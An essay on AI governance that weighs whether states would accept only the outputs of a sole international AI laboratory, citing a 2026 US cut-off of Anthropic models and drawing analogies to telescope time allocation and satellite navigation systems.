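In November 2025, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues warned in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that medium-sized powers would have to choose between "dependency" and "weakness". If they relied on American or Chinese AI, its owners could copy their data, worsen the service or cut them off. If they avoided it, their economies and armies would fall behind.

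Seven months later, on 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026), the order made no exception for Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy or Japan, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners.

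Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that a few early testers, including the American company Cisco, kept a preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Anthropic restored the service on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

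India is Anthropic's second-largest market. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals there for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, and calls to use open or Chinese models instead.

This is good evidence that even an allied government can't count on remote access. It is weaker evidence against relying on outputs, since a ministry would have kept any results it had already downloaded. But the country hosting a sole laboratory could stop new results as abruptly as the United States stopped Fable.

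### Who chooses the questions

Even permanent and reliable outputs would have a serious drawback, because whoever holds the model decides what to ask it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn that developers of the most advanced AI may not focus on global needs. The drug industry has a poor record on such needs. Of the 1,393 new drugs that companies brought to market between 1975 and 1999, only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis.

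Suppose a state has 100 problems an advanced AI could solve. Most other countries share 60 of them, such as common cancers and the need for better batteries. The other 40 are local, such as a disease of the state's main crop. The laboratory's published results cover the 60. If the state can also commission ten results of its own, it can solve 70 problems. The remaining 30 include emergencies and defence.

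Even a laboratory that favoured no state would tend to neglect local problems. If 150 member states are all in this position, the laboratory can solve their shared problems with 60 results, each helping all 150 states. Solving all the local problems would take another 6,000 results, each helping only one state. A laboratory that wanted to do the most good per result would therefore solve the shared problems first. If it could produce 500 results a year, it would have 440 left for local problems in the first year, or fewer than three per state. In reality, shared and local problems are less sharply divided, since neighbouring countries often have the same crop diseases and rivers.

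A laboratory can also harm a state by doing research the state would never have requested. Early in the twentieth century, German chemists learned to make nitrogen fertiliser from air. Chile's government had been getting much of its revenue from exports of natural nitrate, and the industry collapsed. A laboratory that published a cheap substitute for cobalt would help most of the world but harm the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the supply, in a similar way. The Congo might reasonably want a vote on the laboratory's programme, or at least some warning and compensation.

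### How commissioning could work

If states could commission results, they would have some control over which questions the model worked on, while the model stayed in the laboratory. Astronomers already share rare instruments this way. To use the Hubble Space Telescope, an astronomer submits a proposal. Panels of other astronomers rank the proposals, and the telescope's staff carry out the winning observations and send back the data. Hubble has time for only a minority of the proposals, but its managers reserve some time for urgent requests, such as observing a star that has just exploded. Chile hosts several of the world's largest ground-based telescopes, and its astronomers get about 10% of the observing time on them.

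A ministry would first send the international AI laboratory a description of its problem, its own data, and the criteria for an answer. It would also say whether the laboratory could publish the result. Countries with good scientists would write better requests, as they presumably do for telescope time, so the laboratory would need to lend staff to countries that lack such scientists.

Reviewers would then check whether the request is dangerous. They would have to check the output too after running the model, because the answer to a harmless question can be dangerous, as with the pesticide that a small change would turn into a poison.

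Ranking the requests would cause the most arguments. If the laboratory could complete 500 a year and divided them by population, India would get about 90 and the smallest island states none. If it divided them equally among its 150 members, India would get three, the same as Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. The laboratory could instead guarantee each member two requests, which would use up 300, and award the other 200 through a competition that favoured joint requests. Twelve countries whose cassava crops had the same disease could then file a single request with a good chance of success.

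A state would need supporting data with each answer, an estimate of how likely the answer was to be wrong, and the chance to ask follow-up questions. If a ministry's chemists found that the laboratory's molecule poisoned rats, they would need a different one. If follow-ups counted as new requests, the state could spend its whole quota on one drug.

A public register of requests would let members see whether the laboratory was serving its host first. It would also show everyone what each member was worried about, so states would want to keep some requests off it.

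### When commissioning turns into access

Suppose 15 of the 30 unsolved problems in the example are ordinary, five are emergencies and ten concern defence. The laboratory could cover the ordinary ones by raising the quota from ten to 25. If it also ran an emergency desk that answered within a day, the state could solve 90 of its 100 problems.

More requests would leave less time to check each one. Fifty reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year can spend 160 hours on each of 500 requests. If all 150 states used a quota of 25 requests, the reviewers would have about 21 hours per request, which might still be enough. If the states asked 10 million questions a year, or about 180 a day each, the reviewers would have 29 seconds per question. Software would have to do most of the checking, as it does today for requests from AI companies' customers.

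A state that could ask so many questions could divide a dangerous project into small parts that each looked harmless. It could also use the answers to train an imitation of the model. Neither would be practical with 25 requests a year and a person reading each one.

Checking is also harder when states need results quickly. Reviewers may be able to approve a treatment for a new infection within a day, especially if outside scientists can examine it immediately. But a government under cyberattack might need an answer within minutes, before anyone could review it properly.

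The ten defence problems are the hardest, because a defence ministry wouldn't want foreign staff to read its questions. The laboratory could run the model on sealed hardware. Only the ministry would see the questions and answers, and an automatic filter would block dangerous ones. But if the filter failed, the staff might never find out. A state with private, fast and unlimited answers would have remote access to the model, even if the treaty described the arrangement differently.

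Remote access would still be safer than giving states the weights. But Dennis and colleagues point out that wider access to capable systems makes them easier to misuse, including to develop biological weapons, and that the harm could cross borders. Ho and colleagues propose a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would spread access to leading AI, but acknowledge that it might be unable to distribute its systems widely because they would be dual-use.

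States with access could still be coerced. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its public services and then be threatened with losing it unless it changed its policies. They add that a powerful state could restrict trade in technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for an agreement that kept it ahead. Some governments would see a treaty with a sole laboratory as such a deal.

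A laboratory that stopped at 90 problems out of 100 would avoid the worst of these risks. It would serve health and agriculture ministries well but defence ministries badly, which could be a problem because defence ministries strongly influence whether a country signs a security treaty.

### Satellite navigation

The United States gives everyone free use of GPS. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, and the signals don't reveal how to build or launch a satellite. The receiver sends nothing back, so its owner learns their position immediately without revealing it to the United States. GPS therefore offers the speed and privacy that commissioned results would lack, though it provides only position and time. It also provides some military capability, because anyone can use the signals to guide a drone or a missile.

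Most countries rely on GPS and have never tried to replace it. Russia, China, the European Union and India built their own systems, for different reasons:

- Russia inherited GLONASS from the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite in 1982 for its armed forces. The Soviet military would hardly have relied on an American signal, however good it was.
- China's government gave national security and economic development as its reasons for BeiDou in a 2016 white paper. A popular story traces the system to 1996, when American interference with GPS supposedly sent Chinese missiles off course near Taiwan. Nobody has confirmed this, and China had already started work on BeiDou in 1994.
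- The European Union wanted Galileo to be under civilian control, since armed forces ran both GPS and GLONASS. It also hoped to create jobs. In 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe would otherwise become a vassal of the United States.
- India's Department of Space named self-reliance and assured availability as its aims in a 2021 draft policy. Indian newspapers often add that the United States refused India GPS data during its 1999 conflict with Pakistan, but the official case doesn't depend on that story.

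These governments pursued their own satellite systems even after the United States improved GPS. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, and kept the precise one for its military. It then gave everyone a much more accurate signal. The European Union approved Galileo's development two years later, China began its second generation of satellites in 2004, and India approved its system in 2006. They wanted a signal that nobody else could switch off, which the United States could not provide by improving GPS.

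Some other capable countries decided that a fully independent system wasn't worth building. Britain lost access to Galileo's encrypted government signal when it left the European Union. It considered building its own system for an estimated £3–5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020. Japan built satellites that make GPS work better between its tall buildings and mountains, and only later planned enough of them to work without GPS. Independence can also be hard to maintain. By 2025 only four of India's navigation satellites were fully working, the minimum needed to find a position.

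Satellite navigation is an encouraging precedent for sharing only AI's outputs, since well over a hundred countries are content to receive the signal alone. But none of them had to promise never to build a rival system. They can also now switch to another system if they lose GPS, and most phones already use several at once. China, whose signature an AI treaty would need more than almost any other, is one of the four powers that insisted on having their own system.

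### Why a state might accept outputs anyway

The best argument for output-only sharing is that most states couldn't build an advanced AI even without a treaty. According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, a leading AI chip, and China had the equivalent of 231,000. The other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. A single leading training run might cost about $6.6 billion by 2028, on a cluster of chips worth about $20.6 billion, though these projections are rough.

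Dennis and colleagues argue that a state in a weak position may gain more by cutting its own AI spending and accepting shared benefits, if it can trust that they will be delivered. Suppose a national programme costs 10 and has a 2% chance of producing a system worth 200. The expected return is 4, an expected loss of 6, so the state would do better to close the programme even if the laboratory's outputs were worth nothing. A state with a 30% chance would expect a return of 60 and a profit of 50, so it would want outputs worth at least 50, or something else to make up the difference.

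But countries that can't build advanced AI alone might be able to build it together. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of medium-sized powers that would pool their chips, data and researchers. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of those 87 presumably live in the United States and would have to agree to move. Even so, France or Japan would lose more from a ban than their separate prospects suggest, because a ban would also rule out the partnership. Members of the partnership would get guaranteed access to the models and a share in governing them. A sole laboratory could offer states the same, but it would then be sharing power with them.

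States would also lose remote access to the world's best models, which they can buy now. A bank in Nairobi, for example, can pay an American company to use one. Under output-only sharing, it couldn't buy access to the laboratory's model, and nobody else would be allowed to train an equally good one. The cut-off of June 2026 showed that such access is unreliable, but most customers would prefer a service that failed for 18 days to no service.

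Some governments might also sign for safety, because an AI disaster could harm countries that had no part in causing it. Governments have rarely raised this concern at large meetings. The New Delhi declaration mentions security, but mostly recommends voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation. The remarks on AI that Zhang reports from the BRICS summit are about its opportunities. Governments that see AI mainly as a source of growth would expect a lot in return for giving it up.
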